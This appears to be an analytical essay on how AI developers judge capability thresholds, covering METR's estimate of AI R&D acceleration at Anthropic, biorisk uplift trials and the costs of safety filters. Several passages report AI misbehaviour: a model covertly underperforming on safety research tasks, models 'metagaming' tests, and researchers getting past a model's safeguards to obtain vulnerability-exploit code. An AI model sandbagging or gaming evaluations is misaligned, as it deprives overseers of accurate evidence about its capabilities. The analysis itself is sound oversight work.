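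METR agrees with Anthropic in both versions that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it needed other evidence to reach that view. It relied on its own evaluations and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had substantially automated any dangerous field of research. A developer could not use the absence of such reports to decide whether to release a model, because that evidence is available only after release.

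### One jump or a faster pace

Anthropic measures progress over time with the AECI, an index that combines the results of many benchmarks. It is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI publishes. Much as examiners compare students who sat different exams, the method estimates the difficulty of the benchmarks and the ability of the models together, so a model gets more credit for doing well on a hard benchmark. The scale is set so that Claude Sonnet 3.5, from June 2024, scores 130.

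| Model | AECI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 159.46 | 156.30 to 165.46 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160.73 | 157.35 to 167.11 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 161.98 | 158.20 to 169.00 |

Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 differ by only about 2.5 points, and their intervals overlap heavily. The pace of progress is therefore hard to measure from two neighboring models and requires a longer series.

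In September, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had brought a single jump in capability and that progress had since continued at its earlier pace. But a jump and a lasting acceleration can look identical at first. Suppose the capability index normally rises ten points a year. It would rise 18 points in one year with either a one-time jump of eight points or a lasting acceleration to 1.8 times the old pace. The following year would distinguish the two, because the index would rise ten points after a jump and 18 under a lasting acceleration.

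Data from a developer's private models can show sooner whether an acceleration is more than a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump, but that later internal models are not. Including the internal models raised the estimated pace from about 1.7 times the earlier rate, the figure in one of Anthropic's system cards, to about 1.9 times. Outsiders who can see only released models may therefore notice an acceleration later than the developer does.

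The AECI is also limited by the benchmarks it combines, which mostly consist of tasks with clear answers, the kind on which METR found Anthropic's models strongest. If models are improving faster on these tasks than in research judgment, the index will overstate how quickly they are approaching the ability to replace researchers.

### Does more code mean faster research?

Anthropic's August Risk Report said that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code added to the company's product codebases, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). It also said that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Claude was writing most of the code, but the trend line was apparently still straight, so it was hard to say whether AI had accelerated research at all.

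The amount of code a company produces is better evidence of whether a model has reached an autonomy tier than the share the model writes, because a model could write all the code without saving the company's researchers much time. Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out what the eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output implied for research, using assumptions that others at METR dispute.

In a limiting case from the discussion of Kwa's post, engineers spend half their time on code and half on other work, and every project needs both in fixed proportions. If writing code became instant, they could spend all their time on the other work and finish twice as many projects, so they would produce at most twice as much code. In this model, code output could rise eightfold only if the other work had taken at most one-eighth of their time to begin with.

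If it took more than that, at least one assumption is wrong. AI may have sped up the other work too, in which case research really is much faster. Or engineers may be using more code per project, because code now takes so little effort to write that they write it for ideas they would once have rejected. One participant in the discussion described testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often. In that case, code output could rise many times over with little effect on progress.

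A straight trend line is just as ambiguous. If the index is accurate, the line rules out a large recent change in the overall pace, but it doesn't show what the pace would have been without AI. Anthropic calls its use of recent models a key factor in maintaining the current pace. If Anthropic is right, research is faster than it would have been without AI but no faster than it was in the past. That is not enough to meet the July wording of Anthropic's threshold.

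A developer could better judge whether AI is contributing to its rate of progress by also tracking its staff and computing power. If these were growing more slowly than before but progress stayed steady, AI would be a likely explanation. A randomized trial would be a more direct test. The developer could withhold AI from some projects and compare how quickly they and the rest reached results, although this would be expensive and would miss benefits that spread from one project to another.

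Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that researchers would have to be roughly four to nine times as productive for the overall pace to double. Methods would have to improve about two to three times as fast. The estimate assumes that labor and computing power for experiments matter equally to that improvement, so speeding up methods by a given factor requires the square of that factor in labor.

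The same reasoning can also start from what staff report and work forward. The table is based on the assumptions that methods normally account for half of all progress and that computing power keeps growing at the same rate.

| Speedup of researchers | Speedup of methods | Speedup of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

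In an April survey, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive on average, while the company estimated that the pace of overall progress had less than doubled. The first row shows that both could be true. By November, according to Cotra, staff were informally reporting that they were about 12 times as productive, which would be enough to double the pace of progress. But METR suspects that the April answers were too high, and the later ones may be too.

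Cotra adds that the required speedup grows with time, because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. She roughly estimates that sustaining a doubled pace of progress after several months would require about a tenfold speedup. The figure depends on the assumed balance between labor and computing power, which nobody has measured well.

### METR's assessment inside Anthropic

Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, METR tried to measure the acceleration directly. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 staff, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results and says that METR took no payment.

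The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The AECI alone gave 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the index gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

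Including models from all developers reduced the estimate from 1.9, which is close to a doubling, to 1.4, which is well short of one. METR says the difference could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR also tentatively estimated that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

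If 80% means AI's share of the extra speed, the two estimates together imply that AI alone would have multiplied the pace by about 1.6, which is less than a doubling. A rise from 1 to 1.9 adds 0.9, of which AI would account for 0.72. Without AI, the pace would therefore have been about 1.18 times the earlier rate, and 1.9 divided by 1.18 is about 1.6.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the basis for METR's judgment that AI caused most of the speedup. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but it adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

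The assessment also casts doubt on how Anthropic described its position in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the August Risk Report was less certain than the public one. The private version's central estimate of acceleration was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

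No method described here can distinguish an estimate of 1.97, which is just below two, from one of 2.03. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the assessment, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

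### Findings for current models

The table gives each developer's own finding on AI research, and METR's view where it assessed the same model.

| Model | Date, 2026 | Developer's finding | METR's view of full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | Below the threshold | Agreed, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June | Below the threshold | Unlikely for projects of several weeks |
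| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September | Below the threshold | Unlikely for projects of several weeks |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November | Below the threshold | Unlikely, with uncertainty |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | High, not Critical | – |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November | Not High | – |

The table leaves out Google DeepMind's Gemini 4.

The dispute over Mythos 5.2 is about the pace of progress. No one involved argues that the model can replace Anthropic's whole research staff. Anthropic released the model on November 9, four days after METR published its estimate that the pace had roughly doubled. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts Anthropic's other main findings for the model but strongly objects to its finding on pace. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks METR's results show that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

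There are good reasons to doubt that anyone has demonstrated a doubling. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, while the threshold concerns AI progress as a whole, and the range of estimates extends well below two. But the definition also counts a doubling that the company expects, and days before the release Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

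## When a company cannot rule out that a tier has been reached

After testing a model, a developer may conclude that it has reached a tier, conclude that it has not, or be unable to rule out that it has. Anthropic and OpenAI both turned on their stronger biological safeguards for the first time after an inconclusive finding.

A commenter in the forum discussion *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* asked how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one that Anthropic treats as if it had. Users would notice no difference, because both have the same protections. But an inconclusive finding is provisional. The developer should keep testing and can remove the extra safeguards if the model proves to be below the threshold.

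### Ruling out and ruling in

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes two kinds of test. A rule-out test covers abilities that a dangerous model would need, so a model that fails it is probably below the threshold. A rule-in test is much harder to pass, and a model that passes it has probably crossed the threshold. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests. Rule-in tests usually involve trials with human participants, which are harder to run.

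A rule-out test works like the written part of a driving test, which can show that someone isn't ready to drive but not that they are. Similarly, a model that passes every rule-out test may not be dangerous, but the developer no longer has evidence that it is safe.

In two long virology exercises, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling the tier out, a score above 80% as ruling it in, and anything between as requiring further evaluation. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) acknowledges that determining a model's status takes longer as models approach a threshold. Inconclusive findings are therefore most likely for models near a threshold, where the answer matters most.

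### Who has to prove what

The three companies' policies treat unclear evidence differently. Anthropic's rule in the table comes from *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, the company's announcement of the Opus 4 decision.

| Policy | What triggers stronger safeguards | What unclear evidence leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | The model reaches the threshold, or Anthropic has not determined that it is "sufficiently far below" | The stronger safeguards apply |
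| OpenAI, version 2 | The model reaches the threshold | The Safety Advisory Group can ask for deeper research, and work on safeguards starts once a crossing looks likely |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | The model reaches a CCL or, for a lesser response, a TCL | Alert thresholds warn that a model may be approaching a CCL |

Anthropic's 2025 rule required the company to show that a model was safe enough without the stronger protections. OpenAI's framework does not require the company to show this before finding that a model has not reached a tier. Its Safety Advisory Group may conclude that a model has not crossed the threshold if the model's automated test scores stay below marks set in advance. But the group can also weigh other evidence, and OpenAI has repeatedly applied stronger safeguards without being sure that a model required them.

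The burden of proof can also vary between tiers at one company. Anthropic put Claude Mythos 5 in CB-1 because it lacked compelling evidence to the contrary, but kept it out of CB-2 despite thinking the model was near the border. In effect, Anthropic assumed the model was in CB-1 but not CB-2 unless strong evidence showed otherwise.

The right burden of proof depends on the consequences of each mistake. If a developer wrongly concludes that a model is below a threshold, it may release a dangerous model without adequate protection, and it cannot take back stolen weights or information that users have obtained. If it wrongly treats a model as dangerous, it delays its product, spends more on computing and obstructs legitimate work, but it can correct the mistake later.

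Suppose that safeguards impose a loss of 1 unit whether or not the model has reached the tier, and that going without them causes a loss of 50 units if it has. If the safeguards work perfectly, they are worth having once the chance that the model has reached the tier exceeds 1 in 50. If they prevent only half the loss, the chance must exceed 1 in 25. In both cases, a developer should act long before it thinks the model has more likely than not reached the tier.

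"Cannot rule out" does not indicate what probability the developer has in mind. One company might use the phrase for a 2% chance and another for a 40% chance. Taken literally, it would cover almost every model, since no set of tests can exclude a dangerous ability with certainty.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic began planning stronger protections before it had the results for Claude Opus 4. It had found that its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the threshold to need only ASL-2 protections, but expected later models to come close. It therefore decided to apply ASL-3 protections to its next frontier model even if it had not established that the model needed them. It wanted to have the protections ready in time and start improving them early.

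It then tested Opus 4 and a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4. In the main uplift trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group used basic internet resources, and the other groups also had one of the models with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

The control group scored 25% on average, the group with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic calculated a 2.53-fold uplift for Opus 4. It considered uplift of up to 2.8-fold acceptable and uplift of 5-fold or more a significant additional risk.

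| Test | Marks | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | Acceptable up to 2.8 times, significant added risk from 5 times | 1.70 times | 2.53 times |
| Long virology exercise 1 | Rules out below 0.50, rules in above 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Long virology exercise 2 | Rules out below 0.50, rules in above 0.80 | 0.635 | 0.72 |
| Knowledge questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

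On a literal reading, Opus 4 passed the uplift trial, because 2.53 is below 2.8. But Anthropic judged the result "sufficiently close" that it could not rule out the tier. The small size of the groups supports that judgment. The uplift would have been exactly 2.8 times if the control group had averaged 22.5%, and in a group of ten, one person scoring 25 points lower would have reduced the average to that level.

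The upper mark, an uplift of 5 times, was impossible to reach. The control group scored 25%, so even a perfect score would have given an uplift of only 4 times. *Claude 4 You*, a commentary on the launch, points out that an uplift of 5 times would have required a score of 125%, and quotes a reply acknowledging that the metric "caps out". Anthropic's alternative mark, a raw uplift of 0.8, would also have been unreachable if it meant a gap of 80 percentage points, because the largest possible gap was 75. The trial could therefore help rule the tier out, but it could not have shown that the model had reached it.

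The other evidence was mixed. Opus 4 passed the rule-in mark on one virology exercise and scored in the middle zone on the other. Some outside testers told Anthropic that the model performed qualitatively differently from any they had tested. But every participant in the uplift trial made critical errors, and Opus 4 did slightly worse than earlier Claude models on the knowledge questions. Anthropic considered those questions unreliable because people graded the answers by hand.

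Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 without determining that the model had crossed the threshold. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said the company was unsure whether it could rule out the risk that a novice terrorist could use the model to make a much more destructive weapon. Under the rule in Anthropic's announcement, ASL-3 was mandatory because the company had not determined that Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold. Anthropic nevertheless described applying ASL-3 as a precaution its policy allowed.

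Ho and Berg, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, asked exactly how Anthropic reached its conclusion. The same question applies to its decision to leave Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. Sonnet 4 fell in the middle zone on both virology exercises, and its uplift trial used an earlier version that Anthropic thought was probably less capable. The company expected further testing to confirm its finding, and outside experts had found the model clearly weaker than Opus 4. Even so, the evidence left more room for a dangerous mistake with Sonnet 4, because that model received the weaker protections.

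### OpenAI's first High rating and the Astra finding

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and run code to complete tasks for users. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it would treat the system as High for biology and chemistry, although it lacked "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, quoted in *GPT Agent Is Standing By*, called the agent the first model the company had classified as High for biological risk.

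OpenAI's earlier models were already very close to the High threshold. Each recent improvement looked minor on its own, but the company believed that such improvements could together bring a model to High.

The test results did not show a large jump. SecureBio gave ChatGPT agent ten hard questions that depended mainly on searching the literature. It answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. On a selection of questions from the VCT, it did no better than o3. Seven outside experts thought it would particularly benefit graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. They also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. The evidence that it helps was therefore strongest for people with more training than the High threshold requires.

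OpenAI had described its preparations in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), published a month before the release. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive protections. NTI's *Risky Business* praised the company for acting without definitive evidence. OpenAI later used almost the same wording when it rated GPT-5 High.

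OpenAI applied the same standard to cybersecurity in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in its Astra model, a conclusion it had reached the night before, after several days of tests. A finding that a model has reached Critical can require OpenAI to halt all further development, but the company paused only the internal Astra activities that did not meet its new security requirements.

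OpenAI took 25 days to confirm the rating. It gathered more evidence, including results from a new version of one test, which it used because it worried that Astra had been exposed to material from the old one. In biology, the uncertainty has lasted much longer. More than a year after releasing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI was still unsure whether GPT-6 Astra was High.

### How tests go wrong

Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's capability, because users may later find better ways to work with it. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing before it answers or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low.

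The number of attempts counted can change a score substantially. On a set of creative biology questions, Opus 4 averaged 0.45, but it scored 0.81 when Anthropic counted only the best of 30 answers to each question. Anthropic preferred the average because a malicious user could not tell which answer was right. That is a good reason when answers are hard to check, but a user with some way of checking them would score somewhere between the two figures.

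Testers may also test the wrong version of a model. On one of Anthropic's virology exercises, the finished models outscored the versions without safeguards, even though those versions are supposed to show more of what a model can do. Products can also change during testing. While SecureBio was testing ChatGPT agent, the system began answering after one short step instead of a long series of searches and calculations, and its scores on two sets of questions fell below o3's. A developer can reduce this risk by testing several versions and using the best result, as Anthropic did for Opus 4 on one virology exercise.

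A developer cannot use a saturated test to rule out that a model has reached a tier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already beaten the expert average on the VCT, so Opus 4's higher score was little help in determining whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. If a developer does not replace its saturated tests, more of its findings will become inconclusive even if its models are no more dangerous.

Some errors make a model look too capable. Some computational biology tasks were meant to measure reasoning, but Anthropic found that models could do well on them by looking up published results or recalling them from training. OpenAI had a similar problem with models that could search the web, and it lowered one of o3's earlier scores after removing contaminated questions. A developer that corrected only the errors that make models look weak would overstate how dangerous its models are.

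A model may also recognize that it is being tested. This need not distort its score, but it does if the model changes its behavior in a way that undermines what the test is meant to show. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about how it will be graded or monitored, and measures it only in the model's written reasoning. OpenAI warned that observing no failures in its alignment tests did not establish that Astra was reliable.

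A finding of "not reached" is especially unreliable if the model deliberately underperformed. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had covertly done worse work on some safety research tasks. If a developer suspects this in a capability test, OpenAI's framework calls for elicitation that overcomes it or a cautious upper estimate of the model's possible score. If a model could hide about 16 percentage points, as Astra did when OpenAI told it to do badly, a score of 41% on a test with a threshold of 54% would not rule the tier out, because the model might be capable of about 57%.

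### Are findings biased toward "not reached"?

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a forum post that followed the Mythos 5 system card, argues that developers' findings are biased toward "not reached" even when everyone acts in good faith. The post attributes this bias to the reliance on substitute tests. A developer needs evidence covering almost the whole process to show that a model has reached CB-2, but can conclude that it has not by pointing to one part that is missing or uncertain.

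Suppose a project has ten parts, with a separate test for each, and a fully capable model passes each test 90% of the time. If the results are independent, the model will pass all ten only about 35% of the time. A developer that requires all ten passes would therefore miss nearly two out of three fully capable models.

Developers judge their own models, and finding that a model has reached a tier also places a burden on them. The burden is greatest at the top tier, where OpenAI's framework can require a halt to development. Even a company that hides nothing may examine worrying results more skeptically than reassuring ones. METR feared this had happened when Anthropic followed up only with staff whose survey answers implied more risk.

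Developers sometimes accept that burden, as OpenAI did when it declared Astra Critical for cybersecurity after delaying parts of the model's development and release. But testers can demonstrate cyber capabilities directly, by having a model attack test systems. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that the danger from biological capabilities is harder to observe, measure and understand. Difficulty of proof therefore seems to explain more of the difference between the two domains than reluctance does, although reluctance is easier to sustain where proof is difficult.

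Outside review is only a partial check. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* supported Anthropic's finding on CB-2, but it relied on the public evidence. If the tests are biased toward "not reached", a reviewer who reads their results fairly will reach a conclusion with the same bias.

### What precaution costs

Treating every model whose tier is uncertain as dangerous can hinder legitimate work. Anthropic considers it inevitable that its filters will sometimes block legitimate requests, and it offers exemptions to vetted users. OpenAI warned that its new checks on Astra could slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity and tasks with no obvious connection to security.

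When dangerous requests are rare, most of the requests that even an accurate filter stops are harmless. Suppose that 100 out of a million biology requests are dangerous, and that a filter stops 95% of the dangerous requests and 0.5% of the others. It stops 95 dangerous requests and about 5,000 harmless ones. Stopping those 95 may justify the inconvenience to legitimate users if the model has reached the tier, but if it has not, the blocked answers would have given an attacker little help.

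Precaution can also make a tier less informative. OpenAI has applied the High label to ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, though their abilities differ greatly. Someone who sees only the label cannot tell which of them, if any, was the first that could really help a novice cause severe harm. A government that wanted to respond once a model had that ability would not know from the label when this had happened.

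These drawbacks are a weak reason to withhold safeguards at the lower tiers, where a developer can filter a narrow range of requests and relax the filter later. They give a company more reason to report its finding about capability separately from the safeguards it applied. For example, it could say, "We have applied High safeguards because we cannot rule out High capability." The safeguards would protect people as well as they would if the company had simply rated the model High, and the company could still announce later that a model had definitely reached that tier. Precaution is more burdensome at Critical, where it could mean halting development, but failing to recognize that a model had reached that tier would also do much more harm.

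### Margins and intermediate levels

A safety margin gives a company a rule for deciding when a result is too close to a threshold. Anthropic could, for example, have decided in advance that it would not rule out the tier for any model with an uplift above 2 times. Opus 4, at 2.53 times, would then have triggered stronger safeguards automatically, while Sonnet 4, at 1.70 times, would not. The choice of 2 would still be a judgment, but the company would have made it before seeing which model it affected.

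Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold "scaling buffer" in effective compute, meant to ensure that a warning came well before a model became dangerous. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, the buffer would last about ten months. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It had relied on rough estimates instead. A margin in test scores is easier to apply, but it is a weaker guide to how much time remains.

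The forum post on warning levels proposes keeping CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and adding levels between them. Each new level would depend on something a developer can measure, such as how quickly people finish a task with the model's help or how often they have to correct the model. The developer would commit in advance to which result triggers each response. Partial evidence would then count in favor of stronger safeguards, and the developer would have to justify not acting.

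This would address the bias directly, because a developer's own rules would require a response without proof of the whole process. Anthropic strengthened protections for Mythos 5 without finding that it had reached CB-2, but the post objects that no prior commitment required this. The proposal does not do the hardest part, which is defining the levels, and its author does not claim the expertise to do so. A measurable result is useful only if it tracks the danger, and intermediate tests can saturate, as rule-out tests have.

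Google DeepMind's TCLs are existing levels of roughly this kind, but only one of the two deals with uncertain evidence. The TCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is almost identical to the corresponding CCL. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* uses "significant" harm for the TCL and "severe" harm for the CCL, but does not explain how to tell the two apart. A developer that cannot tell whether a model helps novices would have the same difficulty at both levels. The TCL for stealth and situational awareness uses a "cannot rule out" standard, so an inconclusive result is enough to place a model in that level.

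Anthropic found a simpler remedy for its former AI R&D-4 threshold. Reaching that threshold required a written case that the company had dealt with the risks from misaligned models. By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it increasingly hard to rule out the threshold without relying on subjective judgments. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. Comparing two models is much easier than deciding whether one could replace a researcher. But writing a report is far less disruptive than halting development, and a developer might be less willing to let such a comparison trigger the safeguards for a Critical model.

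## What follows for release when a tier is reached

A developer that finds a model has reached a tier, or cannot rule that out, has five broad choices. It can release the model to the public behind filters, offer it only to vetted users, keep it for its own staff, delay it until better safeguards are ready, or stop developing it. The companies' policies set conditions for release but mostly leave the choice to company leaders.

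| Policy and tier | What the company requires or plans | What it leaves to judgment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Sufficient safeguards before deployment | Which safeguards are sufficient, and who gets the model |
| OpenAI, Critical | Safeguards during development as well, and a halt until the company has specified adequate ones | Which safeguards are adequate |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Filters on weapons-related requests and strong security for the model's weights | How broad the filters are, and who is exempt |
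| Anthropic, CB-2 | Protections at least as strong, over a wider range of uses | How wide the range is |
| Google DeepMind, CCL | A safety review before release and, for AI research, before large-scale internal use | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable, given what other public models can do |

Only OpenAI's Critical tier comes with a rule about stopping, though Anthropic once had a broader one. The AI Monitor's *The Voluntary Brake* says that Anthropic promised in earlier versions of its policy not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the necessary safeguards were already in place. Version 3.0 replaced that promise with safety roadmaps, regular Risk Reports and commitments that depend partly on what competitors do. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer pauses while less careful ones continue, the world may end up less safe. That may be true in some cases,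 but Anthropic itself now has to judge which cases those are.

Keeping a model inside the company prevents public misuse, but someone could still steal the weights, and the model could still cause harm through its own actions.

### One model in two forms

In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as CB-1 and judged it below CB-2. Anthropic blocked requests about most of biology and chemistry, although it could have kept its existing filters, which blocked only a small selection of requests related to biological weapons.

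Anthropic's reasons, given when it launched the model on June 9, were that well-resourced groups might seek help with very risky research and that models had become better at real scientific work. Both reasons have more to do with CB-2 than with CB-1. A developer can list many of the topics that matter for known weapons and block them. But work on a novel weapon may look like ordinary research, so a filter broad enough to block it will also block a lot of ordinary research.

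Anthropic therefore offered the same model in two forms. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, but when its classifiers detected a request about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user was told. Mythos 5 had some of the classifiers removed and was for vetted users.

Each group of vetted users was to get only the access it needed, which limits the damage a dishonest user could do after passing the vetting. Cyberdefenders received the model without its cybersecurity filters. A planned program for biologists would remove the biology and chemistry filters but keep the cybersecurity ones.

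Willison (2026), a technology blogger, quotes Anthropic as saying that Fable 5 would give less effective help with some AI development work without telling the user. An AI researcher therefore cannot tell whether Fable 5 has made a mistake or Anthropic has limited its help, whereas biologists know when a weaker model has answered them. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations. Willison believed this was the first time the company had announced hidden interventions of this kind.

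### The June suspension

Three days after the launch, Anthropic suspended everyone's access to both forms of the model. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it received an export control directive on June 12 barring access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it could not block only foreign nationals.

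The government's concern was cybersecurity, with no stated connection to biology. Its letter cited national security authorities but gave no specifics. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

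Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. The company argued that a narrow bypass of this kind was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying that standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. It also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process.

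Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. On June 26 the government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change.

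The episode shows that a developer can withdraw a model within hours if it runs only on servers controlled by the developer or its partners. It provides little evidence about whether the biological filters worked.

### What the filters cost biologists

At launch, Anthropic said that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never switched to the weaker model. That average doesn't show how unevenly the switching affected different groups of users. If biologists accounted for 3% of sessions and every one of those sessions triggered a filter, the share of all sessions that switched could still be below 5%.

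Biologists whose requests triggered the filter could still use a capable model, so they lost only the difference between that model and Mythos 5. In blind comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos 5's hypotheses in molecular biology to those of Opus models about 80% of the time. The company also said Mythos 5 had helped its protein design experts speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. The tenfold figure probably overstates the loss, because outside biologists could still use Opus for some of the same work.

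Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced narrower filters on August 7. In the company's tests, the new filters sent biology requests to the weaker model about 85% less often. Fable 5 could now answer many more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology, and give doctors and nurses more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to an Opus model, which by then was Opus 5.

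The size of the change suggests that Anthropic later considered most of the biology requests it blocked at launch safe to answer. The company knew it would block many harmless requests, but said that waiting for better filters would have delayed the public release by weeks or months. It therefore chose a large inconvenience for people with biology questions over a smaller one for everybody.

A better filter can't entirely solve the problem, because harmful and beneficial research sometimes involve the same work. Anthropic points out that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Researchers developed the blood-pressure drug captopril after isolating toxic components of snake venom. In such cases, the identity of the person making a request may be a better indicator of danger than the request itself, which is the main argument for vetted access.

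Vetted access for biologists came slowly. In June, Anthropic expected some biomedical researchers to get access within weeks. In August, when Anthropic announced more support for scientists, most researchers in biology and chemistry were still limited to Opus models. In September, Anthropic reported in *Made with Fable 5.1* that it had enrolled the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government. At that time, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organizations.

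By then biologists were losing more from the delay. Outside laboratories tested proteins that Mythos 5.1 had designed to bind to 12 targets, and nearly 50% of the designs worked, compared with a typical rate of 10–15%. At those rates, a team that wanted ten working designs would need to test about 20 instead of 67 to 100. Anthropic kept Mythos 5's biological restrictions for the new model because it judged the model was still below CB-2.

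In September, Anthropic loosened another safeguard, its requirement that customers let it keep records of their Fable 5 traffic for 30 days. It had kept the records partly to detect attacks spread across many requests. After complaints about privacy, it developed a system in which business customers store the records themselves and, by default, carry out any human review. Until that system was ready, eligible customers could use the model without any retention. Filters still checked their requests, but Anthropic was less likely to notice a pattern that no single request revealed.

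### When the filters were not running

Anthropic introduced biological filters with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that until April 2026 the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on the company's models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

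Outside vendors had vetted these contractors. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic said that many vendors' screening could not have stopped even the kind of person CB-1 is about. If one in 10,000 of the contractors had wanted to cause serious harm, the group would have included five such people.

The internal setting that disabled the filters also disabled the records reviewers would have used to find misuse. Anthropic describes its protection as several layers, each of which may catch what another misses, but these two failed together for eleven months without anyone noticing.

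Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written. Of the 1,197 transcripts it flagged as high risk, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that might have had both harmful and legitimate uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

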